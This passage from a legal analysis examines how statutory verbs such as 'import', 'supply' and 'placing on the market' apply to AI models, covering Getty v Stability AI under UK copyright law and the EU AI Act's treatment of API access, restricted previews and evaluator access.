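Sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 list the ways of infringing copyright by dealing in copies that somebody else has made. They include importing into the UK, possessing in the course of a business, selling, hiring out, distributing, and "offers or exposes for sale or hire". Bell escaped conviction because the statute in his case did not pair "offers" with "exposes". The object of every verb on the list is "an article which is... an infringing copy of the work". An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

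Getty argued that the weights were the article. Stability replied that an article must be a physical object, and that the weights were in any case not a copy of anything.

Smith found that model weights could be an "article". Getty had cited intangible examples, such as newspaper articles and articles of a constitution, and Stability had cited a legal dictionary that listed many physical ones, but she thought the word took most of its meaning from its context. Another section of the same Act defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". If an electronic copy can infringe copyright, it would be strange if the rules on dealing in infringing copies did not cover someone who deals in it electronically.

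Stability argued that Parliament knew about electronic copies in 1988 and could have mentioned intangible articles if it had wanted to cover them. Smith replied that people then kept electronic copies on floppy disks and magnetic tape, and that Parliament could not have deliberately excluded cloud storage because it did not exist. She applied Lord Wilberforce's test from the abortion case and treated cloud storage as a new fact of the same kind as those Parliament had dealt with. Stability also argued that intangible things cannot be imported, citing a judge's remark that importation happens when goods are physically received. Smith confined that remark to the facts of its case, which was about shoes. She saw no ambiguity that would have allowed her to consult the parliamentary debates.

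This reasoning is weak where Smith describes the cloud as intangible storage "with no physical instantiation", because cloud providers keep data on physical drives in data centres. This could matter on appeal. If the article were the drive with the data on it, a British user who downloaded the weights would not have imported an article, because the user's drive was already in Britain.

**Are the weights an infringing copy?** Getty lost on this question. It argued that the Act's test concerns how the weights were made, and that making them in the UK would have involved infringement because training had involved copying its photographs. It did not claim that the weights contained the photographs.

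Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), in which a memory chip held a copy of Sony's data for a fraction of a second. The court decided that the chip was an infringing copy, but only while it held the data. Getty took this to mean that an article need not retain a copy, but Smith held that it must have contained one at some point, which the weights never had. The weights held patterns learned from the pictures, not the pictures themselves. Stability's expert, Thomas Brox, had explained that the training dataset took up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights of the first versions were a 3.44-gigabyte file, roughly 64,000 times smaller.

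Getty also asked for a purposive reading, arguing that a company could otherwise do its copying abroad and bring the results into Britain. Smith answered that if a model isn't an infringing copy, Parliament cannot have intended to treat it as one. That is rather circular, because the question was what Parliament meant by "infringing copy". Her better point was that the Act protects works against copying and that the word "copy" in that phrase must be given meaning.

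The finding depends on the evidence in the case, so a claimant who could show that a model had memorised their images would have a different argument. The experts agreed that models of this kind can memorise individual training images, but nobody had shown that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's.

In case she was wrong about whether the model was an infringing copy, Smith also applied the Act's verbs. Stability had put the weights of several later versions on Hugging Face for anyone to download, and she found that there had been many UK downloads, perhaps millions. She found that each download was an importation, whether the importer was the user or Stability, because the Act requires only that someone has imported the article. She also found that Stability had distributed the weights in the course of business. These findings could not change the result, but they are an unusually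 direct judicial application of a list of verbs to open-weight release.

Smith reached the opposite conclusion about hosted access. DreamStudio, Stability's web application, ran on servers outside the UK, and its users never received a copy of the model. Getty accepted that this was not importation, and Smith held that providing a remote software service could never infringe these sections, however she interpreted the rest of the Act. The same was true of Stability's API. The judgment lists version 1.6 among the distributed versions, but this is probably a slip, because Stability offered that version through its API and, by Smith's earlier account, had never published its weights.

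So most of Stability's early users may have been outside these provisions. In October 2022 its founder said DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, while the company reported more than 200,000 downloads in a press release.

The first versions of Stable Diffusion reached the public through the Hugging Face and GitHub pages of CompVis, a research group at a Munich university. Stability had provided the computing power, announced the release and linked to those pages from its website. Getty argued that this amounted to making the model available. Smith held that Stability had only shown people where to find the weights, and that CompVis had published them. The ruling shows that a court may consider whose account the files were on. It doesn't mean that a company can always avoid responsibility by having a partner upload them, because Getty had given up any claim that Stability was jointly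 liable with CompVis.

**The verb "uses" covered hosted access.** Some of Stable Diffusion's images carried a distorted version of Getty's watermark. Under the Trade Marks Act 1994, a company infringes if it "uses" a protected sign in the course of trade without permission. Stability argued that the watermarks resulted from users' actions, but it lost in part. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty's success was narrow and covered only versions 1 and 2. For version 1, the claim succeeded only for DreamStudio and the API, because Smith had already held that Stability was not responsible for the downloads. Stability had therefore "used" Getty's mark through a hosted service, even though nobody could have "imported" that service.

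In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, a High Court ruling dated 16 December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on copyright but did not let Stability appeal on trade marks. According to Wiggin, a law firm, she thought that reasonable lawyers might differ on what "infringing copy" means and that the answer could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explains that the case moved to the Court of Appeal in 2026, where Getty was to ask the judges to find Stability liable after all.

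Getty could still lose in the Court of Appeal for a different reason. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the court might consider the parliamentary debates that Smith declined to consider, which Stability says support a physical meaning of "article". Even if Getty won, Stability could presumably stop offering downloads and keep serving British customers from servers abroad, because the weights enter the UK only in the downloadable version.

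### Receiving a copy and using a service

| Case and conduct | Words in the statute | What the recipient got | Did the words cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Microsoft v AT&T* | "supplies" components | A master copy, which it copied again | No, for the later copies |
| *ClearCorrect* | importation of "articles" | A data file | No |
| *News Corp* | "newspapers" | Digital editions | No |
| *UsedSoft* | "first sale" of a copy | A lasting copy, for a fee | Yes |
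| *The Software Incubator* | "sale... of goods" | A lasting copy, for a fee | Yes |
| *Aereo* | "to perform" publicly | A video stream | Yes |
| *Getty*, downloads | imports or distributes an article | A copy of the weights | Yes, but the article wasn't an infringing copy |
| *Getty*, hosted access | imports an article | Images | No |

The clearest pattern in these cases concerns whether the verb describes a transfer or an activity. "Supplies", "sells", "imports" and "distributes" describe a transfer from one person to another, and no court in these cases applied such a verb to a service that left the customer without a copy. "Performs" and "uses" describe activities, which a company can carry out from its own servers. Asking whether a verb requires a transfer therefore gives a good first guess about whether it covers API access. "Makes available" is harder to classify because it can describe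 either a transfer or an activity. *Tom Kabinet* shows a legislature resolving this ambiguity by including online access in the definition.

Delivering a copy helps to bring conduct within a transfer verb, but it isn't always enough. ClearCorrect's staff in Pakistan delivered a file, and the Federal Circuit held that it was not an "article". The High Court, interpreting the same word in a British statute, held that a file could be one. The statutes explain some of the difference, since the American one relies on physical remedies at the border and the British one has a neighbouring section about electronic storage. The rest is probably a difference in method. The Federal Circuit looked for the meaning of "articles" when Congress enacted the statute, while the High Court asked whether the British word could extend to new technology.

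Interpretive method doesn't explain every outcome, though. Smith read the 1988 Act in light of its purpose, and Getty still lost. The British judges in *News Corp* also started from purpose but limited "newspapers" to printed ones. In *Microsoft*, Ginsburg could have reasoned from purpose too, since Congress had passed section 271(f) to stop companies avoiding patents by finishing their products abroad. She thought Congress had closed one specific gap and not every gap like it. Purpose helps only if the court describes it broadly enough to include the new technology.

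The difference between punishment and civil remedies explains even less, because none of these cases was a prosecution. They concerned damages, import bans, tax, resale rights and an agent's compensation. The companies that escaped did so without relying on the legality principle or the strict reading of penal statutes, which a criminal defendant would have as additional arguments. Criminal and civil law can also share wording. Section 107 of the 1988 Act makes it a crime to import or sell "an article" that the defendant has reason to believe is an infringing copy, so a criminal court could well adopt Smith's reading of "article".

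Most of these disputes were about a noun in the statute. Courts asked whether software was a component, data was an article, a website was a newspaper, or weights were a copy. A statute that names AI models or AI systems as its object avoids much of that argument. A company can still argue that the verb doesn't cover what it did, but that argument is weaker for a company that publishes weights than for one that keeps them on its own servers.

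## What do the verbs of the EU AI Act mean?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, although its duties start on different dates. It bans a few kinds of AI system, such as some used for social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for others it classes as high-risk. A separate chapter requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks.

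Most of these duties depend on somebody performing one of the Act's operative verbs. Slightly reworded from the European Commission's *Article 3*, the three main definitions are:

- Placing on the market (Article 3(9)) is making an AI system or general-purpose model available on the Union market for the first time.
- Making available on the market (Article 3(10)) is supplying a system or model for distribution or use there, as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.
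- Putting into service (Article 3(11)) is supplying an AI system for its first use and its intended purpose. The supply may go directly to a deployer, meaning the organisation or professional who will use the system, or be for the supplier's own use in the Union.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does not change these three definitions.

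The terms "making available" and "placing on the market" come from EU law on physical products. They are standard terms in a common template that the EU adopted in 2008 for its product rules, which now cover goods as different as toys, lifts and civil explosives. The European Commission explains both terms in its manual, the *Blue Guide* (2022).

The AI Act doesn't copy the template exactly. As the European Commission's *What does 'making available on the market' of a tyre mean?* shows, the EU's market surveillance rules cover "any supply" of a product for "distribution, consumption or use". Article 3(10) of the Act has "the supply" and leaves out consumption. A lawyer arguing as Bell's did would have a poor case that the drafters meant to cover less, because models aren't consumed the way fertiliser is, and it is hard to think of a supply that "any" would cover and "the" would not.

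### Supply

The Act doesn't define "supply", so the Commission's account of it in the Blue Guide matters a great deal. The Commission counts as supply any offer that could lead to the actual supply of a product already manufactured, and its examples are advertising campaigns and "an invitation to purchase". Lord Parker cleared Bell because a priced knife in a window was only an invitation, but on the Commission's reading that invitation would be enough if the knife had already been made.

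The offer or agreement must involve at least two people and concern the transfer of ownership, possession or "any other right" in the product, apart from intellectual property rights. It can be a sale, loan, lease or gift, and doesn't require a physical handover. But a few paragraphs later, the Commission's description of placing on the market says "any other property right" instead. The two wordings should match, because placing on the market is only the first making available.

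The difference hardly matters for a toy, but it could matter for software, because a customer can pay for the right to use a program without acquiring any property in it. Recital 97 of the AI Act lists APIs among the ways to place a model on the market, which suggests that the legislature did not want the narrower wording.

The European Commission has also read "placing on the market" broadly for AI in particular. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which cover the Act's bans, treat any means of supply as a possible way of placing a system on the market, according to Freshfields.

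A manufacturer doesn't place a product on the market by showing it under controlled conditions at a trade fair, provided that a visible sign explains that the product can't go on sale until it complies. Keeping a product in the manufacturer's stock doesn't count either. Britain's 1961 amendment went further, because it applied to shopkeepers who merely possessed flick knives for sale.

### Distribution, territory, commerce and price

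The words "for distribution or use" prevent a supplier from avoiding the Act by dealing only with resellers. A company that passes a model to a distributor has supplied it for distribution, even if no end user has used it yet.

"On the Union market" concerns where the product is going. The provider's location is irrelevant, since Article 2(1)(a) also applies to providers in third countries. Under the Blue Guide, a product offered online is on the Union market if the seller targets end users in the Union. A website that is merely accessible there is not enough. Authorities look at where the seller will deliver, which languages it uses and how customers can pay. A manufacturer that supplies a component for a product meant for export has not made the component available on the Union market.

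The Commission interprets "in the course of a commercial activity" as providing goods in a business-related context, which a non-profit organisation can do. The relevant factors include how regularly the supplier provides the product, what the product is like and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count as commercial. Earlier editions of the Blue Guide said that sales between consumers were generally not commercial, but Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) notes that the Commission removed this guidance, which leaves more room to argue that such sales are commercial.

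These factors leave a lot of room for argument about academic groups and volunteers who publish models. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2026) counts non-commercial models among the Act's possible loopholes.

Article 3(10) of the AI Act covers supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A company therefore can't argue from *UsedSoft*, where the Court of Justice found a sale partly because Oracle's customers had paid for a lasting copy, that giving a product away is not a supply. The supplier must still be engaged in a commercial activity, but a company can do business while charging nothing for a particular product.

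### What "first" refers to

A product must meet the rules in force when it is placed on the market. The Blue Guide applies "placing on the market" to each item rather than to a type of product. If a factory sells one toy before a new safety rule takes effect and an identical toy afterwards, only the second has to meet the rule.

Applying this to a model requires deciding what counts as the individual item. If each copy of the weights counts, every download might be a new placing on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest otherwise. Section 2.2 treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through any later development by the same provider. The examples in section 3.1.2 include uploading a model to a public repository "for the first time". The Commission doesn't discuss copies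 directly, but on this approach a developer apparently places a model on the market once, however many people download it.

The 2026 amendment uses both ways of counting for AI systems. Recital 39 on EUR-Lex covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the new requirements apply to them. If a provider has lawfully placed at least one unit on the market by then, it may keep supplying other units of the same type and model without extra duties, as long as the design stays the same. A system can therefore have many units, but the date of the first one counts for all of them.

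Providers that placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have a separate transition period and have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's Blue Guide isn't entirely consistent about timing. When a foreign seller aims an online offer at EU customers, the guide treats the goods as made available before anyone buys them, so that inspectors can act. But it says that goods bought directly from outside the EU are placed on the market only when a customer's order is confirmed. Placing on the market is defined as the first making available, so it shouldn't come after the goods have already been made available.

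### Putting into service

Putting an AI system into service, as defined in Article 3(11), does not require a commercial activity. A city council that builds a system for its own staff can put it into service without offering it to anyone else, and the definition of "provider" expressly includes public authorities. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, promotional material and technical documentation.

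EU product law usually leaves out things that a manufacturer makes for itself, but individual laws can bring them in, as the Machinery Directive does. The AI Act does the same for AI systems by adding "own use" to the definition. (The Commission's general guidance is less clear than it looks here too. Cooley points out that one example in the 2022 edition suggests that a manufacturer places a product on the market by supplying it to its own employees, which appears to conflict with the usual exemption.)

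"Supplying" something to oneself sounds odd, especially as the Commission's account of supply requires at least two people. The German version of the Act reduces the problem by using two different nouns. Article 3(10) uses *Abgabe*, which suggests handing something over, and Article 3(11) uses *Bereitstellung*, or provision. The French version uses *fourniture* in both places, just as the English version uses "supply".

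### Which verb governs which object?

Article 2(1) lists the people to whom the Act applies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its current text. The table below combines that list with the definitions in Article 3.

| What happens | Who is covered if it is an AI system | Who is covered if it is a general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
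| Someone places it on the market | Providers, importers and product manufacturers | Providers |
| Someone else makes it available after that | Distributors | Nobody |
| Someone puts it into service | Providers and product manufacturers | Nobody |
| Someone uses it | Deployers in the Union | Nobody |
| Someone uses its output in the Union | Providers and deployers in third countries | Nobody |

Article 2(1) also mentions authorised representatives of foreign providers, and affected people in the Union, without giving either group a verb.

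The short column for models looks deliberate. Article 1(2), which describes the Act's subject matter, draws the same distinction between models and systems. So does the definition of a provider, which covers anyone who develops a system or model and places "it" on the market or "puts the AI system into service". Because the definition repeats "the AI system" instead of using "it" again, the drafters probably meant to limit the second verb to systems.

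Some of the Act's exceptions use these verbs more loosely. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems "or AI models" developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research on systems or models before they are "placed on the market or put into service". If nobody can put a model into service, it is not obvious what Article 2(6) does for models. The High Court used a similar argument in *Morrisons*, where the company's reading would have made an exception for messenger boys pointless.

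But those exceptions concern AI models of every kind, and a reader can match each verb with the noun it fits, so they are weak evidence against a distinction that the drafters made three times in the provisions on scope. Recital 97, which discusses models that a company uses in its own internal processes, is harder to reconcile with that distinction.

The legislature used the same verbs in July 2026, when it banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but the conditions differ for suppliers and deployers. A supplier breaks the ban if the system is meant to make such images, or if it foreseeably produces them without major technical changes and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using the system to make such images. The same company could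 therefore be in breach under one verb and not under another.

### How the Court of Justice would read the list

Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. It usually considers a provision's wording, its context and the objectives of the rules it belongs to (*Merck*, 292/82, 1983). All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so interpreting a provision means comparing them (*CILFIT*, 283/81, 1982). If the versions differ, the Court looks to the purpose and general scheme of the law (*Bouchereau*, 30/77, 1977). A company that relied on the German *Abgabe* in the sense of handing over would also have to account for the French *fourniture*, which fits a service more easily.

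*CILFIT* would also have counted against Bell. The Court explained there that EU law has its own terminology and that its concepts don't necessarily mean what they mean in national law, so the English contract-law meaning of "offer" would not have settled the case.

The Court decided a case similar to *Fisher v Bell* in *Dimensione Direct Sales v Knoll International* (C-516/13, 2015). An Italian company had advertised replicas of famous furniture designs to German customers. EU copyright law gave the owner of the designs control over distribution to the public "by sale or otherwise", and the company argued that an advertisement was not a distribution. The Court held that the owner could stop the advertising even if nobody had bought anything. Its ruling expressly covered invitations to submit an offer, which is how English law describes a shop display.

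The Court went further in *Syed* (C-572/17, 2018). A Stockholm shopkeeper was prosecuted for selling clothes that carried rock-music designs without permission, and he kept more of them in storage. The Court held that the stored clothes could also infringe the distribution right if they were identical to those in the shop and he actually intended to sell them. Both rulings concerned a statute with a catch-all, "or otherwise", which Article 3(10) lacks, but they show that the Court gives little weight to when an offer arises under national contract law.

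The Act's purpose won't always help a regulator argue for a broad reading. Recital 1 gives the Act's aims as improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, as well as protecting people (Council of the European Union, 2024). A company can plausibly argue that a broad reading would discourage the uptake the legislature wanted.

**Recitals.** The Court held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (215/88, 1989) that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998) it added that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from a law's provisions, and in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (C-136/04, 2005) that a recital cannot justify a reading clearly contrary to their wording. So a recital can confirm that "supply" includes a particular distribution route, if the word can have that meaning, but it can't add a verb to the Act's provisions.

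In practice the line is less firm. The EU's air passenger regulation gave passengers a fixed payment for a cancelled flight but not for a delayed one. In *Sturgeon* (C-402/07, 2009), the Court extended the payment to passengers who arrived at least three hours late, relying on equal treatment, the regulation's purpose and a recital that mentioned long delays. An English court applying *Inco* would have found this difficult, because the omission didn't look like a drafting error. The ruling made airlines pay for something the regulation didn't list, but the payment was compensation rather than punishment.

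### Fines and the legality principle

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for prohibited AI practices is 7% or €35 million.

Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the legality principle. A company would argue that fines of this size are criminal in substance, whatever the Act calls them. It might not need to win that argument, because the Court held in *Könecke* (117/83, 1984) that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis even if it isn't criminal.

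This protection is weaker than it sounds, as *AC-Treuhand* (C-194/14 P, 2015) shows. A Swiss consultancy had organised meetings for a cartel of chemical manufacturers but did not trade in the chemicals itself. EU competition law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the consultancy argued that neither the wording nor earlier case law covered a mere organiser. The Court upheld its fines. It held that the legality principle lets courts clarify a rule gradually if the result was reasonably foreseeable, and that the consultancy should have foreseen it, with legal advice if necessary. Courts could expect the same of large AI developers, which have ready access to legal advice.

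### What the Commission's guidelines can and can't do

According to paragraph 9 of the Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, the guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They cannot create a duty that the Act doesn't contain. The *Blue Guide* isn't binding either, and Noerr's *EU's new Blue Guide* criticises the Commission for sometimes using it to stretch legal definitions beyond their wording. This criticism matters for the AI Act because section 3.1.2 of the guidelines refers readers to the *Blue Guide* for the general meaning of "placing on the market".

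Guidelines still have some legal effect. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005), the Court held that when the Commission publishes rules about how it will act, it can't depart from them in a particular case without a good reason. A provider that stays within the guidelines could cite this ruling to challenge an unexpected fine. The guidelines also make enforcement more foreseeable, so a company that ignores one of their examples will find it harder to claim it had no warning.

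No court appears to have interpreted the three definitions yet. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identified two Court of Justice cases, C-806/24 and C-245/25, as the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) describes C-806/24 as a Bulgarian dispute over unpaid telephone bills.

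MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) summarises another Bulgarian request, on whether software that simulates road accidents is a high-risk system. Regulators have given little guidance through enforcement either. About a year after the Act's first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them.

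### How much of *Fisher v Bell* survives?

An AI company would struggle to repeat Bell's argument about the meaning of the verb. The legal meaning of "offer for sale" is narrower than the everyday one, but EU product law gives "supply" a broader meaning than it has in everyday use, one that includes advertisements and invitations. Even Lord Parker's method might favour the Commission, because a judge who assumed that the EU legislature knew the legal meaning of its words would probably start with product law.

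The argument about the closed list is stronger. Article 2(1) has no catch-all, and the legislature listed several verbs for AI systems but only one for general-purpose models. Anyone who wants to apply the Act to a model that nobody has placed on the market has to explain why "putting into service" is not listed for models. *Sturgeon* shows that the Court of Justice sometimes fills such a gap, but that case was about compensation. If the Commission had imposed a fine under the Act, *Könecke* would give the Court a good reason to keep to the literal wording.

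A company could also accept the ordinary meaning of every verb but argue that a condition attached to it was not met, for instance because its activity was not commercial or it did not supply the Union market. Bell could not argue this, because the 1959 Act applied to "any person" and he was plainly trading in Bristol. Such arguments may be more useful to AI developers than arguments about what the verbs mean, since they depend on facts about the release that a developer can partly choose.

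## Is a model behind an API "placed on the market"?

Businesses can use many leading commercial models only through an API. If API access did not count as placing on the market, the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models would not cover many of the models its drafters had most in mind.

### The argument that it is not

Article 3(10) requires the supply of a model, and an API customer never gets one. A car hire company supplies a car, which the customer drives away. A taxi passenger also pays for the use of a car, but nobody would say that the taxi firm had supplied one. On this view, an API customer is like the taxi passenger. The words "for distribution or use" don't help the regulator, because they describe the purpose of a supply and apply only if the model is supplied.

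EU product law was designed for things that pass from one party to another. Manufacturers label them, importers check the labels, and inspectors can order a recall. The court rulings on verbs such as "sells" and "imports" also suggest that those verbs apply to things that are transferred.

The best statutory support comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected hardware and software that, like the AI Act, dates from 2024. It applies to "products with digital elements", and its definition of making available, which Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 - 12)* reproduces, has the same wording as the AI Act's except for what is being made available. Yet the law mostly leaves out software as a service, which the supplier runs and customers use over a network.

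The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a hosted service only as part of a product. It defines a product to include its "remote data processing solutions" (Springlex, 2024), so a cloud service that lets people control their smart home devices from a phone is covered along with the devices. Recital 12 leaves other cloud services to a separate directive on network security. A developer could therefore argue that EU legislators, who used "placing on the market" in both this act and the AI Act in 2024, didn't think the phrase covered hosted software.

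### The argument that it is

That comparison is flawed because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes stand-alone services through its definition of the regulated product. They are not "products with digital elements", so the question of whether a company has made them available doesn't arise. Under the AI Act, the regulated object here is the model itself, wherever it runs. The smart home example even slightly supports the Commission, because the manufacturer places the cloud software on the market together with the device even though the software stays on the manufacturer's servers.

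The new Product Liability Directive is a better comparison. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, without the victim having to prove fault, and it applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. The recital that Lexaris reproduces covers software accessed through a network or the cloud, or "supplied through a software-as-a-service model", and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. EU drafters were evidently willing to say that a company supplies software that never leaves its servers. This is stronger evidence against the taxi argument than a general appeal to the AI Act's purpose, although the directive concerns compensation, whereas the AI Act can lead to fines.

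Recital 97 of the AI Act deals with APIs directly. It names four ways of placing a general-purpose model on the market: software libraries, APIs, direct download and physical copies. In its 2025 guidelines the European Commission builds on that list. Three of its nine examples plainly involve hosted access:

- an API
- a cloud computing service
- a chatbot that people use through a web page

A fourth, a mobile app with a model integrated into it, usually involves hosted access too.

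### Does recital 97 illustrate the article or enlarge it?

A recital cannot add a rule, so one way to test recital 97 is to ignore its sentence about APIs and see whether the binding text would still cover API access.

A model behind an API is very probably "placed on the market". Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model by what it can do "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so the drafters had more than one way in mind. Article 92 lets the Commission have a model evaluated, and the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* notes that this includes access to the model through an API. So in the Act's terms, someone who uses an API has access to the model, not merely to its outputs.

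Annex XIII, which is as binding as the articles, sets criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk. Under one of them, a model is presumed to have a high impact once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Businesses register for API accounts, while people who download weights often don't register with the developer.

The narrow reading would also produce a strange law. If only supplying copies counted as placing a model on the market, the chapter on general-purpose models would apply mainly to open-weight releases, and Article 53(2) would excuse many of those from the documentation duties because their weights are public. Providers of closed models, about which outsiders know least, would have no duties under the chapter.

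So the sentence about APIs illustrates the article, but another sentence in recital 97 goes further. Under it, a model "should be considered" to be on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and markets that system. Drafters use such wording to include something that might not otherwise count. The sentence is hardly needed for a chatbot, because its users send prompts and receive the model's answers much as an API customer does. It is needed more for a model that runs in the background of a larger product, and the Commission's position is easier to challenge there.

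A company that sells API access to customers in the Union therefore places the model on the market. A developer facing a fine could still argue that a penalty needs a clearer legal basis than "supply". But several provisions and a recital that mentions API access count against that argument, and they would make it hard to claim that the developer had no warning. Even if the argument succeeded, the developer of a hosted chatbot would still be subject to the Act's rules on AI systems, because the chatbot is one.

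### A preview for chosen organisations

One customer in the Union is enough to meet the definition, if the supply is part of a commercial activity. The definition doesn't require an offer to the public.

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how hard this can be to apply. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave access only to a few dozen chosen organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them repair their software first.

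The law firm CMS wondered whether the EU had any authority over the model at that point. Its *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before marketing. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thought Glasswing probably didn't count as such testing.

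This defence looks doubtful. The partners were using Mythos to test their own software, not testing Mythos itself. The exemption also ends once the developer places the model on the market, so it can't be used to show that the developer hasn't done so. That depends on whether anyone in the Union had commercial access.

European authorities did not have access at first:

- **April.** Germany's cybersecurity agency was talking to Anthropic but could not test the model directly, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.
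- **May.** No European bank had the model either, as Brice and Strupczewski (2026), in *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says*, reported.
- **1 June.** Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing.
- **Mid-June.** A US government order forced Anthropic to cut off users outside the United States from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Euronews (2026) reported.
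- **1 July.** The Commission said that Anthropic's invitation to ENISA had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).
- **September.** ENISA got access to Mythos 5, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

Accounts of what happened in June differ. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that ENISA was cut off while some early testers, such as Cisco, kept the preview. According to the Commission, there was no working access to cut off. Either way, no EU body appears to have used Mythos Preview itself.

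That doesn't settle the legal question, because a private company in the Union might have had access when ENISA did not. ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Anthropic was extending Mythos to another 150 companies in 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements. If one of them was in an EU member state and began using the model commercially, Anthropic had placed the model on the Union market. If all the users were outside the EU, the answer depends on how the Act treats models offered only there.

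The Commission avoided committing itself. In April its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic had signed. He said the code required companies to deal with risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. But the code is voluntary, so this doesn't show that the preview was "placed on the market" under the Act. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Regnier said in May the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, "if needed", once its enforcement powers began in August.

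Restricting access can be a way of complying with the Act. According to an article published by GGI, the guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests staged access, vetted users and API-only deployment. If a vetted preview in the Union automatically fell outside the Act, a developer that followed this guidance would escape the duty to reduce systemic risk.

The date of placement also matters because, according to CMS, companies that sign the code must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before placing a model on the EU market. If a preview counts as placing on the market, the assessment is due two weeks before the first EU partner logs in, which could be months before the general release.

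### Access for outside evaluators only

Sometimes the only outsiders with access to a model are testers checking it for dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. CMS reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Evaluators use the model in the everyday sense, but giving them access is probably not placing it on the market. Article 2(8) fits their work much better than it fits Glasswing, because they are testing the model itself. Similarly, under the Blue Guide, handing over a pre-production unit of a physical product for testing doesn't count as placing it on the market. And when a developer pays a firm to evaluate its model, the developer is buying a service, not supplying one. The answer would change if the evaluator kept its account and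 started using the model for its ordinary business.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that a developer planning to sell in the Union still has some duties before marketing. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. It must also document its training and testing, and assess risks that arise during development.

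### A model replaced behind an unchanged API

API customers usually request a model by name. The developer decides which weights run under that name and can replace them without notice. In the Commission's view, whether a replacement counts as a new placing on the market depends on where the new weights came from.

If the developer has only trained the existing model further, the European Commission considers it the same model, so the developer must update its documentation but has not placed a new model on the market. If the new weights come from a fresh pre-training run, they are a new model, and the developer places it on the market when customers in the Union can first use it, even if the name and price stay the same. Customers may be unable to tell which has happened. The Commission acknowledges in its published answers to common questions that finding out may require non-public details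 of the training.

Under the same approach, a heavily advertised release isn't necessarily a new model. The Commission accepts that a version released today may still benefit from the Act's delay until August 2027 for older models if it descends from an older training run. It argues that this rule provides legal certainty, since developers change their models constantly and nobody has found a good boundary between versions.

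This is generous to developers. Under the Blue Guide, important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. The Commission cites that principle in its guidelines when another company modifies a model, but does not apply it when the developer changes its own model. Further training now produces large gains in ability, so the version on sale in 2027 could be far more capable than the one that qualified for the delay.

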